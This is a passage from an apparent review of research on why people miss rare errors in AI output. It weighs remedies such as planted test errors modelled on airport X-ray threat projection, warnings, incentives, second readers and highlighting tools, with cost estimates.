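| Expertise | A statistical method that doesn't suit the data, a contract without a clause that a lawyer would expect, code that fails in unusual cases |

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes both easy and hard-to-spot mistakes in AI feedback on statistics exams. One question was about people who owned dogs or cats, but the feedback mentioned birds and fish. A student could spot that by looking back at the question. Other feedback explained which measure of correlation suits which kind of data but left out that Spearman's is valid for ranked data. A student who is still learning the subject has little chance of noticing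 that omission, however slowly she reads. This is the paper's assumption rather than a result from testing students, but care alone seems unlikely to help.

When users need an outside source to catch an error, attention helps mainly because it may prompt them to look for one. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI-generated persona, an imaginary person whom designers can question about a product. When users asked questions that the persona had no basis for answering, it invented an answer 52% of the time, and users accepted the invention in more than half of those cases. A well-formed reply may give no sign that the persona had no data behind it. Links to sources can help because they make checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on right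 and wrong answers alike.

Users who lack expertise may fail to catch errors even in ideal conditions. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study knew that their task was to judge the answers, saw errors half the time and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They had little reason to let their attention wander and no long run of correct answers to make them complacent. When shown only the answer, they judged 54% of the answers correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

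Experts also miss errors. DHInsights reports an experiment in which doctors were no better than lay people at identifying an AI system's errors in classifying patients. The doctors didn't notice that a treatment had no effect, although the evidence they saw showed that patients recovered equally often without it. Expertise can help people recognise some errors, but they may not use what they know.

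Whether a person can catch an error through care alone can also depend on their expertise. The instructions for the billing program required it to subtract refunds, so anyone who could read Python could have found the defect by checking the code against each requirement. The timetable defect was just as visible in the code, but to find it, a user had to think to ask what happens when one class ends exactly as another begins. Programmers learn to test such boundaries, but a novice told to "check carefully" may never think of it.

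Dissanayake and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many more defects users would catch if they aimed their checks better. When participants tested a risk specific to the task, they resolved 26 of 40 silent defects (65%). In 29 other cases, they checked only in a general way or relied on the supplied tests. If they had tested task-specific risks in those cases too, and succeeded equally often, they would have resolved about 47 of the 71 defects, raising the catch rate from 39% to 66%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who tested the right things may have been better programmers or had easier tasks. Even at that rate, about a third of the defects would have got through, and defects were far more common in this experiment than major errors are in a good assistant's answers.

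## Planting known errors to keep people alert

If people miss AI errors partly because errors are rare, one remedy is to make them more common by planting test errors, which are known errors inserted into the material a person is checking. After the person responds, the system identifies the error as a test and removes it.

Planted errors can measure attention, because whoever planted them can count how many the checker catches. They may also raise attention, because someone who sees errors more often has more reason to expect them. The evidence that they measure attention is stronger than the evidence that they raise it.

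Real errors are a poor way to score a checker, because nobody knows how many they missed. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on security staff who look for fake identity cards, points out that if anyone knew the right answer to each case, a person wouldn't need to check it.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain, a method software testers call error seeding. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and finds 3 real errors in the same batch. If the real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones, the batch contained about 3 / 0.6 = 5 real errors, so she missed about 2. If the planted errors are easier to catch, this estimate is too low.

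The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was an error planted to measure testers' attention. Each tester got only one, so the experiment can't show whether planting more would have made them more careful.

### Threat Image Projection

Many airports plant threats in the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how this system, called Threat Image Projection (TIP), works:

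1. The system chooses a small share of bags, usually 1% to 4%. It adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture on the screener's monitor. The bag itself does not change.
2. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the system tells her at once whether it had added one.
3. If it had, she inspects the same bag again without the added image. If it had not, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives.
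4. The system records whether she caught or missed each added threat, and the airport reviews her score, often every six months.

Screeners know the system is testing them. The European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Scoring one person fairly takes many planted threats. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of them, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as who needs retraining. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 planted threats per screener, depending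 on the period. Screeners saw an average of 345 in six months.

This airport added threats to 2.9% of bags, so a screener had to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100 threats. At the same rate, someone who asks an AI assistant ten questions a day would need most of a year to see 100 planted errors, far longer than a screener. A company could measure its users' average catch rate much sooner. If 400 users each saw one planted error, the company would know that rate to within about five percentage points.

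### Covert tests and real threats

Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to smuggle a real prohibited item through security. Buser and colleagues compared TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests involving bags. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% better odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Of two earlier analyses by the same researchers, one from 2017 found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP scores and covert test results, while the other found none.

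TIP scores overstate how well screeners find real threats. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than of the items in covert tests. One possible reason is that some planted threats look artificial, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners inspect 600 TIP images, with and without the planted threats. About one image in six had visible flaws. Screeners found threats more easily when the threats lay at an odd angle to the items around them, but this raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point.

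The choice of bag mattered more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. Similarly, a company that planted its test errors in short, simple answers would overestimate how many errors its users catch in long ones.

The evidence that TIP makes screeners better at finding real threats is much weaker. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports with TIP detected more threats than those without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt TIP early may also have better training or equipment. In the United States, TIP performance data are classified, which makes the question harder to settle.

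Rising TIP scores are not good evidence of improvement either. Scores rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but screeners may only have learned to recognise the images. The airport said it replaced at least 10% of them each year, so some could have stayed in use throughout.

TIP may also plant too few threats to reduce the low-prevalence effect much. Threats that appear in 2.9% of bags are still rare by the standards of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled.

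### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only one, a form of planting, raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray pictures of bags without feedback. Only 2% of the bags contained a weapon. Among these pictures, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags. Half the bags in each burst contained a weapon, and volunteers learned after each bag whether they had been right. They then missed no larger a share of weapons when weapons were rare than during the bursts. But they made more false alarms, and their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without them stayed about the same. The bursts had made them more willing to report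 a weapon, and they remained so when weapons became rare again.

This remedy took a lot of extra work. Volunteers had to search 400 extra bags containing 200 weapons to do better at finding the 20 weapons in the main task.

Bursts may sometimes improve sensitivity too. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that, in the 2013 experiment, newly trained airport screeners improved in the block with many threats, and the improvement carried over to a block in which threats were rare. Practice could explain part of this, since the rare-threat block came last. Chen and Howe report that sensitivity rose in this experiment and in a similar one with specialists who screen for cervical cancer. They warn that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials.

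To avoid this problem, Chen and Howe planted targets throughout the task. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers had volunteers do a simplified version of this job, either in pairs or alone. Those working alone had half as many ordinary images to read, so they could also read many images with planted targets. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told volunteers about the planted targets, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

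In the first experiment, which used letters, planting probably raised the hit rate, and weak evidence suggested that it improved sensitivity. In the second, the targets were blurred ovals that resembled tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. The hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics. Only 14 people did the initial reading in each experiment. Planting was compared with using two readers, so it might look better compared with a single reader with no help.

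### Scattered test targets

Becker and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they scattered planted targets through an easier search. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays, and students got no feedback on these. For some students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a T, and circled it in red after each response. Others got 50 extra displays in one burst, half of them with a T. Both methods raised detection in the ordinary displays by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

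Real errors come in many forms, so the researchers had students look for two letters, T and O. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the reverse held when every planted target was an O. When a letter made up only a fifth of the planted targets, students found slightly more of the real ones.

The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students. The researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary displays, doubling the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%. One letter made up 80% of the planted targets, and another letter made up the other 20%. With the planted targets, detection of real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

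A fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether feedback was necessary. Detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4% overall, and the improvement was not reliably larger for students who got feedback on the planted targets. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because without it, a planted target can't have that effect on someone who misses it.

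### Where people look and what they report

The eye-tracking results seem to conflict with the view that rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to call something a target. If planting had reduced that reluctance, students should have missed fewer of the targets they looked at directly, but Becker and colleagues found no reliable change in these misses. Students also did not look at more objects before giving up.

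Instead, students looked in different places. Early in each search, they favoured objects that resembled the letter planted more often. If most of the planted targets were Os, for example, they looked at Qs before Ls. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The overall miss rate fell by 7.6 percentage points, and targets that students never looked at account for 5.3 of them. The remaining drop of about 2.3 points, for targets they did look at, is one that an experiment with 32 people could easily fail to distinguish from chance. False alarms were also too rare for the researchers to calculate sensitivity or criterion, so they inferred from eye movements and the steady false-alarm rate that the criterion had not changed.

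The tasks also differed in how hard the targets were to identify. A T is easy to tell from an L once a person looks at it, so a more lenient criterion would add few false alarms. It would add more when people search for weapons in cluttered bags or blurred ovals on a noisy background, and false alarms rose in both of those experiments.

People may also apply a kind of criterion, which the same laboratory proposed in 2024 as the "activation threshold", before they look closely at anything. Planting could lower this threshold for the planted type of target. A test that recorded only yes-or-no answers would then show more hits with few extra false alarms, which looks like better sensitivity.

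Planted errors could help AI users catch any error they half suspect by making them more willing to flag it. If planting only changes where users look, it helps only with the errors they are looking for. For example, a company that plants only invented citations may teach its users to check citations, and they may still miss a wrong dose.

### Frequent feedback in a medical labelling team

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the work of an AI review team. On DiagnosUs, an online platform where people label medical images that companies use to train AI, 290 people judged whether each picture of a white blood cell showed a blast, a type of cell that can be a sign of cancer.

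Two thirds of the images were ordinary work, on which labellers got no feedback. In every group, 20% of these showed a blast. The other third were known images, and labellers learned the right answer after each one. In some groups 20% of the known images showed a blast, and in others 50% did.

Labellers who saw more blasts among the known images missed fewer in their ordinary work but made more false alarms. When blasts made up 20% of the known images used for feedback, labellers missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts in their ordinary work and made false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, the two error rates were much closer.

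Counting known and ordinary images together, blasts rose only from 20% to 30% of what labellers saw. But labellers received feedback and scores only on the known images, and those scores decided who won prizes of up to $30. A labeller who wants to win should be more willing to say "blast" when half of the scored images show one. Epping and colleagues' result may therefore show that people respond sensibly to how an employer scores them, as well as to how often they see a target.

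Known images also allow a company to correct people's answers afterwards. Some labellers gave the probability that a picture showed a blast instead of answering yes or no. Epping and colleagues adjusted these estimates with the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here p is the original estimate and f is the corrected one. α and β come from comparing estimates with the truth on the known images. If α and β were both 1, for example, an estimate of 35% would become 59%, changing the answer from "no" to "yes".

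With the 20% feedback, correcting each person's estimates separately made the results worse, with individuals missing nearly 60% of the blasts. But when the researchers averaged nine people's corrected estimates and adjusted the average again, the group missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. Groups of nine who had answered yes or no missed 28%. An employer could do the same with reviewers' estimates of whether an AI answer is wrong, but nine people would have to read each answer.

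These labellers were judging pictures, at least one in five of which showed a target. Errors in a good assistant's answers are much rarer, and checking a paragraph takes longer than glancing at a cell.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 AI outputs to check, and 0.5% of them, or 5, are wrong. To raise prevalence to 10% by adding outputs with planted errors, her employer needs x of them, where

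(5 + x) / (1,000 + x) = 0.10

This takes about 106 planted errors. In general, raising the prevalence of errors from p to q in a batch of N outputs takes N(q − p) / (1 − q) planted errors. The table starts from a prevalence of 0.5%.

| Prevalence after planting | Planted errors per 1,000 real outputs | Planted errors for each real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 1 |
| 2% | 15 | 3 |
| 5% | 47 | 9 |
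| 10% | 106 | 21 |
| 50% | 990 | 198 |

The employer could instead put errors into correct outputs. Reaching 10% this way would take 95 planted errors and give the reviewer nothing extra to read, but it would put false statements into real work.

None of these experiments measured the benefit of raising the error rate from 0.5% to 10%. If planting errors raised the reviewer's catch rate by 7.6 percentage points, the gain in Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, she would catch 0.38 more of the 5 real errors on average. Checking the 106 extra outputs at three minutes each and $30 an hour would cost $159, or about $420 for each additional real error she catches. If planting instead cut her miss rate from 30% to 7%, the difference between rare and common targets in the 2005 tool-search experiment, each additional catch would cost about $140. Planting could therefore be worth the expense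 when an error costs thousands of dollars, but not for most everyday questions.

Planted errors would also lead a reviewer to raise more false alarms. With a sensitivity (d′) of 2, a reviewer who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad should use a criterion of 2.65 when 0.5% of outputs are wrong, and 1.10 when 10% are. If planting lowers her criterion from 2.65 to 1.10, then in 1,000 outputs she catches about 2.3 of the 5 real errors instead of 0.25, but she also rejects about 18 correct outputs instead of almost none. The lower criterion suits the real error rate only if a miss is about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. That is often true when a false alarm means a three-minute lookup, but it may not be when it means sending good work back to a colleague.

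### Removing the planted errors

At an airport, the planted threat exists only on the screener's monitor, so a missed one can't hurt anybody. A false sentence planted in an AI answer can do harm as soon as someone believes it. How people use the AI system determines whether a company can remove the sentence in time.

| Use of AI | When the system could remove a planted error |
|---|---|
| Approving an agent's actions | Before the action runs, whatever the user decides |
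| Reviewing a queue of AI-written replies | After the reviewer's decision and before the reply goes out |
| Checking a long AI-written report | When the user marks a section as checked, if she does |
| Asking a chatbot a question | At no clear moment, since she may act on the answer as soon as she reads it |

Anthropic's planted command was safe because it could never run, but a chatbot has no similar way to stop a user from acting on a planted error. Even if it reveals the error a minute later, the user may already have closed the window and told her mother the wrong dose of a medicine.

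Planting errors could lose its benefit if the system fails to remove even a small share of the ones the reviewer misses. Suppose she misses 40% of the 106 planted errors, and the system fails to remove 1% of those. On average, 0.42 planted errors escape, slightly more than the 0.38 real errors that planting helped her catch in the first cost example. If planted and real errors are equally harmful, planting does more harm than good.

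The system should also make the user check again after it removes a planted error. Airport screeners inspect the same bag a second time without the planted threat, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system says no planted threat is present. An AI user could make a similar mistake. With 106 planted errors and 5 real ones, about 95% of the errors are tests, so she may start to treat every error as a test and expect the system to fix it.

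### Trust and consent

A user who discovers that an assistant gave her a false answer on purpose may reasonably stop trusting it, even if it corrected itself. Unless the product clearly separates planted errors from real ones, they would also make the assistant seem less reliable than it is. She might stop using one that is wrong once in 200 answers because it appears to be wrong once in ten.

Telling users in advance avoids the worst of this, and it doesn't have to ruin the test. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' experiment had agreed to hidden test cases, and a company could ask its users for the same permission. A sentence deep in the terms of use would be a poor substitute, because few people would know they had agreed.

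Employees may find it hard to refuse these tests, particularly if the scores affect their pay. An employer can plant errors to keep reviewers alert without scoring individuals. If it does score them, a reviewer who has caught five of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere between about 20% and 80%. That range is far too wide to justify disciplining her.

Some researchers have made targets seem more common without planting any. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which searchers who correctly said there was no target were told, 20% of the time, that they had missed one. The searchers found more of the real targets but also made more false alarms. An AI company could do this cheaply, but it would be lying to its users about their work.

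### Errors that nobody has seen yet

Planted errors help users catch real ones only if the two are similar. Airport security staff know roughly what a gun looks like, but AI errors vary far more, and a new model may make mistakes that its predecessor never made.

Planted errors can help even if they differ somewhat from real ones. In Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments, seeing one kind of tool often helped people find another kind that was rare. But according to Chen and Howe, seeing a water bottle in 44% of pictures did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting wrong dates might therefore help users notice wrong prices, since both involve checking a figure. It seems less likely to help them notice that a summary omits an important clause.

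Becker and colleagues suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might make people look for weapons in general, but say this needs testing. If people can look for errors in general in the same way, planting varied errors could help them catch unfamiliar ones. Otherwise, a company would have to plant every type of error often enough to help. With 106 planted errors spread over 50 types, a reviewer would see each type about twice in 1,000 outputs.

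The obvious source of realistic errors is the assistant's past mistakes. A company mostly hears about the ones that users caught, so a collection built from their reports would leave out the errors that everyone missed. Users would score well on it while still missing those errors. To find them, the company would have to pay experts to thoroughly check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody had complained about.

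Planting errors also does little for users who lack the expertise to recognise an error, though feedback that explains each planted error might teach them some of that expertise.

A company could plant errors in practice material instead of real work. Before starting on a queue of AI-written replies, a reviewer could judge 40 old ones, half of them with known errors, and see the correct answer after each. None of those errors could reach a customer, and she would know she was being tested. But the practice could take a lot of time. Wolfe and colleagues used one such session for every 100 ordinary bags. At a minute per reply, that schedule would mean 40 minutes of practice for every 100 minutes of work.

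## Warnings, incentives, second readers and checking tools

Planting errors takes a lot of work, and in a chat there is no safe moment to remove them. Other remedies are meant to make people more attentive by warning them, paying them or slowing them down, while checking tools are meant to reduce the attention a check requires.

### Warnings about AI errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments with a medical task. Participants looked at pictures of dark and light cells and decided whether a patient had a fictitious disease. The more common colour determined the correct answer. An AI system suggested an answer for each of the first 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without AI.

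In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, the warning said only that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants gave the wrong answer when the AI did.

| Warning | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" (experiment 1) | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
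| General (experiment 2) | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| General (experiment 3) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The difference in the third experiment could be due to chance. Across all participants in the two experiments that tested the general warning, the average error rate was about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The warning may therefore prevent about a quarter of these mistakes. People working without AI made hardly any of them.

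The wording of a warning may matter. In the first experiment, another group read the same information phrased as 80% of the recommendations being correct, and erred 20% of the time, but this did not differ reliably from either of the other groups. When the AI was right, warned participants did about as well as the rest, so the warnings did no visible harm. However, anyone could see the right answer by looking at the picture, and chatbot users can seldom check an answer that way.

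Most participants who ignored the risk of error knew about it. Unwarned students in the first experiment guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors. Such people learn nothing new from a notice that AI can make mistakes, which may be why some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents wanted to know which kinds of answer are less reliable.

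The AI in these experiments was wrong one time in six, so the results don't show whether warnings help people catch rare errors. *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect* (Celani and Guevara Pinto, 2024) reports that warning people about the low-prevalence effect has not eliminated it.

### Rewards, pledges and false feedback

People who are paid to catch rare errors lose more by missing one, so they should be willing to report an error on weaker evidence. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested this in several online experiments with 36 people each. Participants looked for three objects at once, and half the displays contained one of them. The most common object appeared in 70% of those displays and the rarest in 10%. In one experiment, finding the rarest object earned seven points and finding the most common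 earned one. In another, each earned two. Participants earned points only for answers given within a second, and the points bought entries in a £25 lottery.

Participants missed the rarest object most often even when finding it paid seven times as much. Unequal pay did narrow the gap in misses between the rarest and most common objects. Measured as an odds ratio, the gap was about 1.8 times as large when all objects paid the same. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had not planned this comparison, which was between two separate experiments, so it needs repeating.

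A participant trying to earn the most points should have cared equally about the two objects, because seven points at a frequency of 10% is worth the same on average as one point at 70%. Frequency evidently influenced people more than the rewards did. Bigger rewards might have worked better, and in an earlier experiment with only one kind of target, rewards restored the detection of rare targets. An employer can pay a reviewer for the errors she finds, but it can't fine her for the ones that nobody discovers.

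Kunar and colleagues tested how feedback affected students who searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer, with 20 students in each group. After each block of mammograms, some students were given invented figures saying that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. These students missed fewer cancers than students without feedback, by 1.63 standard deviations, but their false alarms rose by 1.29 standard deviations. Their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change reliably, so the criticism had mainly made them more willing to report a cancer. Students who were told they were doing better than average performed no differently from those without feedback.

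The researchers then tried criticising students for both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. Misses did not fall reliably, and false alarms rose by 1.03 standard deviations. So an employer who invented bad scores would be deceiving its staff, and any benefit would depend on which scores it invented.

Honest encouragement had mixed results. Signing a pledge to search as well as possible reduced misses by 0.79 standard deviations when students looked for a letter, but had no detectable effect when they looked for cancers. A passage about the dangers of a wrong diagnosis, ending with the hope that the research "may help to save lives", reduced missed cancers by 0.87 standard deviations compared with a neutral passage. Students who read it became more willing to report a cancer. False alarms did not rise detectably, but groups of 20 are too small to rule out a modest rise. These students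 also spent longer on pictures without a cancer.

An AI assistant could use the same approach by stating what depends on an answer, such as the dose a child will receive. This would probably help most when the user had not thought about the stakes, and less when she already knew them, as someone filling in her own tax return knows what a mistake could cost her.

### Delays, breaks and a different question

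Becker and colleagues list a forced wait before responding among the remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Showing people half of each display at a time also failed, as did using an eye tracker to tell them which parts they had not looked at. Video-recording people as they searched improved their detection overall but did not remove the effect.

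A countdown on an approval prompt could stop a user from clicking "approve" by reflex, but she may spend the wait looking at another window. Waiting ten seconds on each of 200 prompts would also take 33 minutes of her day.

Rest breaks can restore attention, as they did in Mackworth's experiment, but they do not make errors more common. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), students had software to help them and a break after every 200 mammograms. In the first experiment, they still missed at least a quarter of the cancers, even though one mammogram in ten contained one.

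*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments with 125 adults in total. Participants picked the item in each display that looked most like a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. The researchers could not detect a low-prevalence effect under this instruction, though it was strong under the usual instructions.

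This method produces a suspect in every display, but most displays contain no target, so someone still has to decide whether the suspect is real. *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* describes an experiment that added this decision. When targets were rare, participants were less likely to accept the item they had picked as a target. The same thing happened with videos of roads. People clicked on the hazard however rare hazards were, but they were less likely to say they would need to respond to it when hazards were rare.

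An AI user may be able to avoid the second judgement by looking up the answer. She could pick the claim in each response that seems most likely to be wrong and check it against a source, even if she believes it. Suppose she does this for 1,000 responses, 10 of which contain an error, and picks the false claim in six of those 10. If each lookup takes a minute and her time is worth $30 an hour, the checks would cost $500, or about $83 for each error found. That would be worthwhile for medical or legal questions but not for recipes. The experiments did not test this method, and picking the most doubtful of several plausible claims may be harder than picking the most T-like letter.

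### Second readers

Two people may catch an error that one would miss, but each may also put in less effort and rely on the other. Psychologists call this "social loafing".

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 images for the letter E, in a task designed to resemble mammogram reading. One image in ten contained a target. Twenty people worked alone, and 40 worked in pairs without seeing their partner's results. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, while the pairs found 70.9%.

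People in pairs put in as much effort as those working alone. Two solo searchers working independently would have found about 64% of the targets between them. The pairs found more than this because their members individually found somewhat more targets than the solo searchers, though that difference could be due to chance. At their members' own detection rates, independent pairs would have found about 73%, so partners found the same targets only a little more often than chance would predict.

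The main drawback of using pairs was the extra time. Pairs spent a combined 15.3 seconds on each image, compared with 8.0 seconds for one person. Over the whole task, they found about 11 more of the 36 targets and made 1.4 more false alarms (3.0 compared with 1.6).

In a second experiment, Cymek scripted marks to look like the work of a very reliable inspector and presented them to second inspectors as a partner's. Second inspectors searched each image for less time than first inspectors did, though they also made fewer false alarms. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

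Cymek describes an earlier experiment that is closer to checking AI text. Second readers spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. A person who checks a report after an AI checker has passed it may be less careful for the same reason.

Second readers do not always help. In two aviation experiments, pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals. Some studies of mammogram reading found a small gain in cancers detected, others found none, and one found that extra false alarms outweighed the gain. Laboratory results are mixed on whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. An employer who pays for two readers should at least keep the first reader's decisions hidden from the second. For most personal questions, using a second reader would be more trouble than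 the error.

### Marking doubtful passages

A tool that highlights doubtful passages could help users without requiring them to be more alert all the time. It sorts an AI system's output into a small part where errors are fairly common and a large part where they are very rare.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a highlighter marks 8 of them along with 50 correct ones. Errors then make up 14% of the marked answers, against 1% of all answers. If a user has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, her best criterion without the highlighter is 2.3, and she catches about one of the ten errors. For the marked answers, her best criterion falls to 0.9, and she catches about four of the eight errors and raises one or two false alarms. Like planting errors, the highlighter raises their prevalence where she looks, but it does so without adding any.

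Radiologists have long used a similar tool called computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks areas of an X-ray that may contain a cancer. In laboratory experiments with untrained searchers, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that marks on the cancer reduced misses, but when the marks were not on the cancer, people missed more cancers and made more false alarms. Kunar wrote in 2022 that CAD had brought little benefit in clinics despite costing more than $400 million a year. Newer AI systems have since improved the workflow of breast screening, according to Kunar and colleagues, but people still miss more cancers when the marks are wrong.

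Highlighting sentences in a chatbot's answer has the further problem that it can't mark an omitted clause, whereas a cancer has a location on the image that can be marked. The omission would be in the unmarked text, which the user has least reason to suspect.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People often start from the answer they are shown and adjust it too little, as the Greek teachers did with the proposed mark of 5. A system can prevent this by asking for the person's own judgement before showing its answer.

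Kunar compared three ways of showing CAD marks to students. Each student searched 1,000 mammograms per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 of the mammograms with cancer and marked nothing in the other 20. In one condition, the marks appeared with the mammogram. In another, students gave an answer and could then choose to see the marks and revise it. In the third, they gave an answer and always saw the marks afterwards.

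Showing the marks only after a first answer worked best. In an experiment with 20 students, this led to fewer misses than showing the marks from the start, especially when the marks were in the wrong place, and it did not increase false alarms. The average reduction in misses was about 0.76 times the standard deviation of the change across students. The method took longer because students had to respond to every picture twice.

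When the marks were optional, students missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, although their false alarms fell from 30% to 17%. They chose to see the marks on only 34% of trials, and did so about as often when there was no cancer as when there was one. A "double-check this answer" button may have the same problem, because users don't know which answers need checking.

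Judging before seeing the software's answer helps only if people make that first judgement carefully, and they may not if they know the answer is coming. In an eye-tracking study that Kunar cites, people who knew they would see computer-aided detection (CAD) marks covered less of the picture in their first search than people who had no CAD. They may have relied on the software to catch what they missed.

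Making a judgement before seeing the AI's output suits questions with a short answer. A nurse can rate her concern for a patient before she sees the AI's prediction, and a teacher can choose a mark before seeing the AI's. Writing a whole report just to check the AI's version makes little sense, but a user can still make part of the judgement first, for example by noting roughly what a total should be or which three points a summary must contain. This takes a minute or so and gives her something of her own to compare with the AI's answer.

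### Evidence links and selective review

Linking each claim to its evidence makes checking faster, so more claims are worth checking. Suppose a user needs three minutes to find the source of a figure, but ten seconds if a link opens the right paragraph. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the cost of a check falls from $1.50 to about 8 cents. If a check catches half of all errors and an uncaught error would cost $200, checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of less than 0.1%, instead of 1.5%.

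Sources also protect people from wrong answers better than explanations do, as Blanchard and colleagues reported, but people rarely open links. A product could put the relevant sentence from the source beside the claim, so that users can compare the two without clicking a link or having to remember the source. A quoted sentence can still mislead, though, if the next one in the source qualifies it.

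Selective review sends the person only the risky cases. If a filter sends a reviewer 100 of 1,000 replies, she can spend ten times as long on each. She may also take each decision more seriously when there are fewer of them and each matters more, which may partly explain why Claude Code users reject far more plans than single commands.

Removing easy cases does not guarantee better judgement of the hard ones. It did not help in Yan's experiment, though unrequested actions were common there from the start.

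The filter also limits how many errors the reviewer can catch. If it sends her 8 of the 10 faulty replies, the catch rate can't exceed 80%, however careful she is. An auditor who reads a random 100 of the 900 replies she didn't review has only about a 21% chance of seeing either of the other two faulty ones.

### When the checking tool misses an error

Automated tools can do some of the checking without any human attention. A program can run code, add up a column or confirm that a cited court case exists, and an AI model can compare a summary with the original document. Boredom doesn't affect these tools. Anthropic's classifier, for example, did as well late in a session as early. Designers also choose how much evidence a tool needs before it raises an alarm.

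The main objection is that a good checker or highlighter rarely misses an error, so users will stop looking for its misses, just as they stop looking for a reliable AI's errors. The experiments with CAD support this. People missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them than when they had no software, and Kunar cites an experiment in which wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare.

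But the tool can still help overall. Suppose a user working alone catches 40 of 100 errors. She then gets a highlighter that marks 80 of them, and she catches 90% of those, or 72. She hardly looks at unmarked passages any more, so she catches only 2 of the other 20 errors. Her catch rate on unmarked errors has fallen from 40% to 10%, but she now catches 74 errors in total instead of 40.

If her habits stayed the same, she would catch fewer errors with the highlighter than without it only if it marked fewer than about 38 of the 100. If it marked 30, for example, she would catch 27 of those and 7 of the 70 unmarked ones, 34 in all. In Kunar's experiments, the CAD correctly marked only 60% of cancers, which is much closer to this limit than a good modern checker should be.

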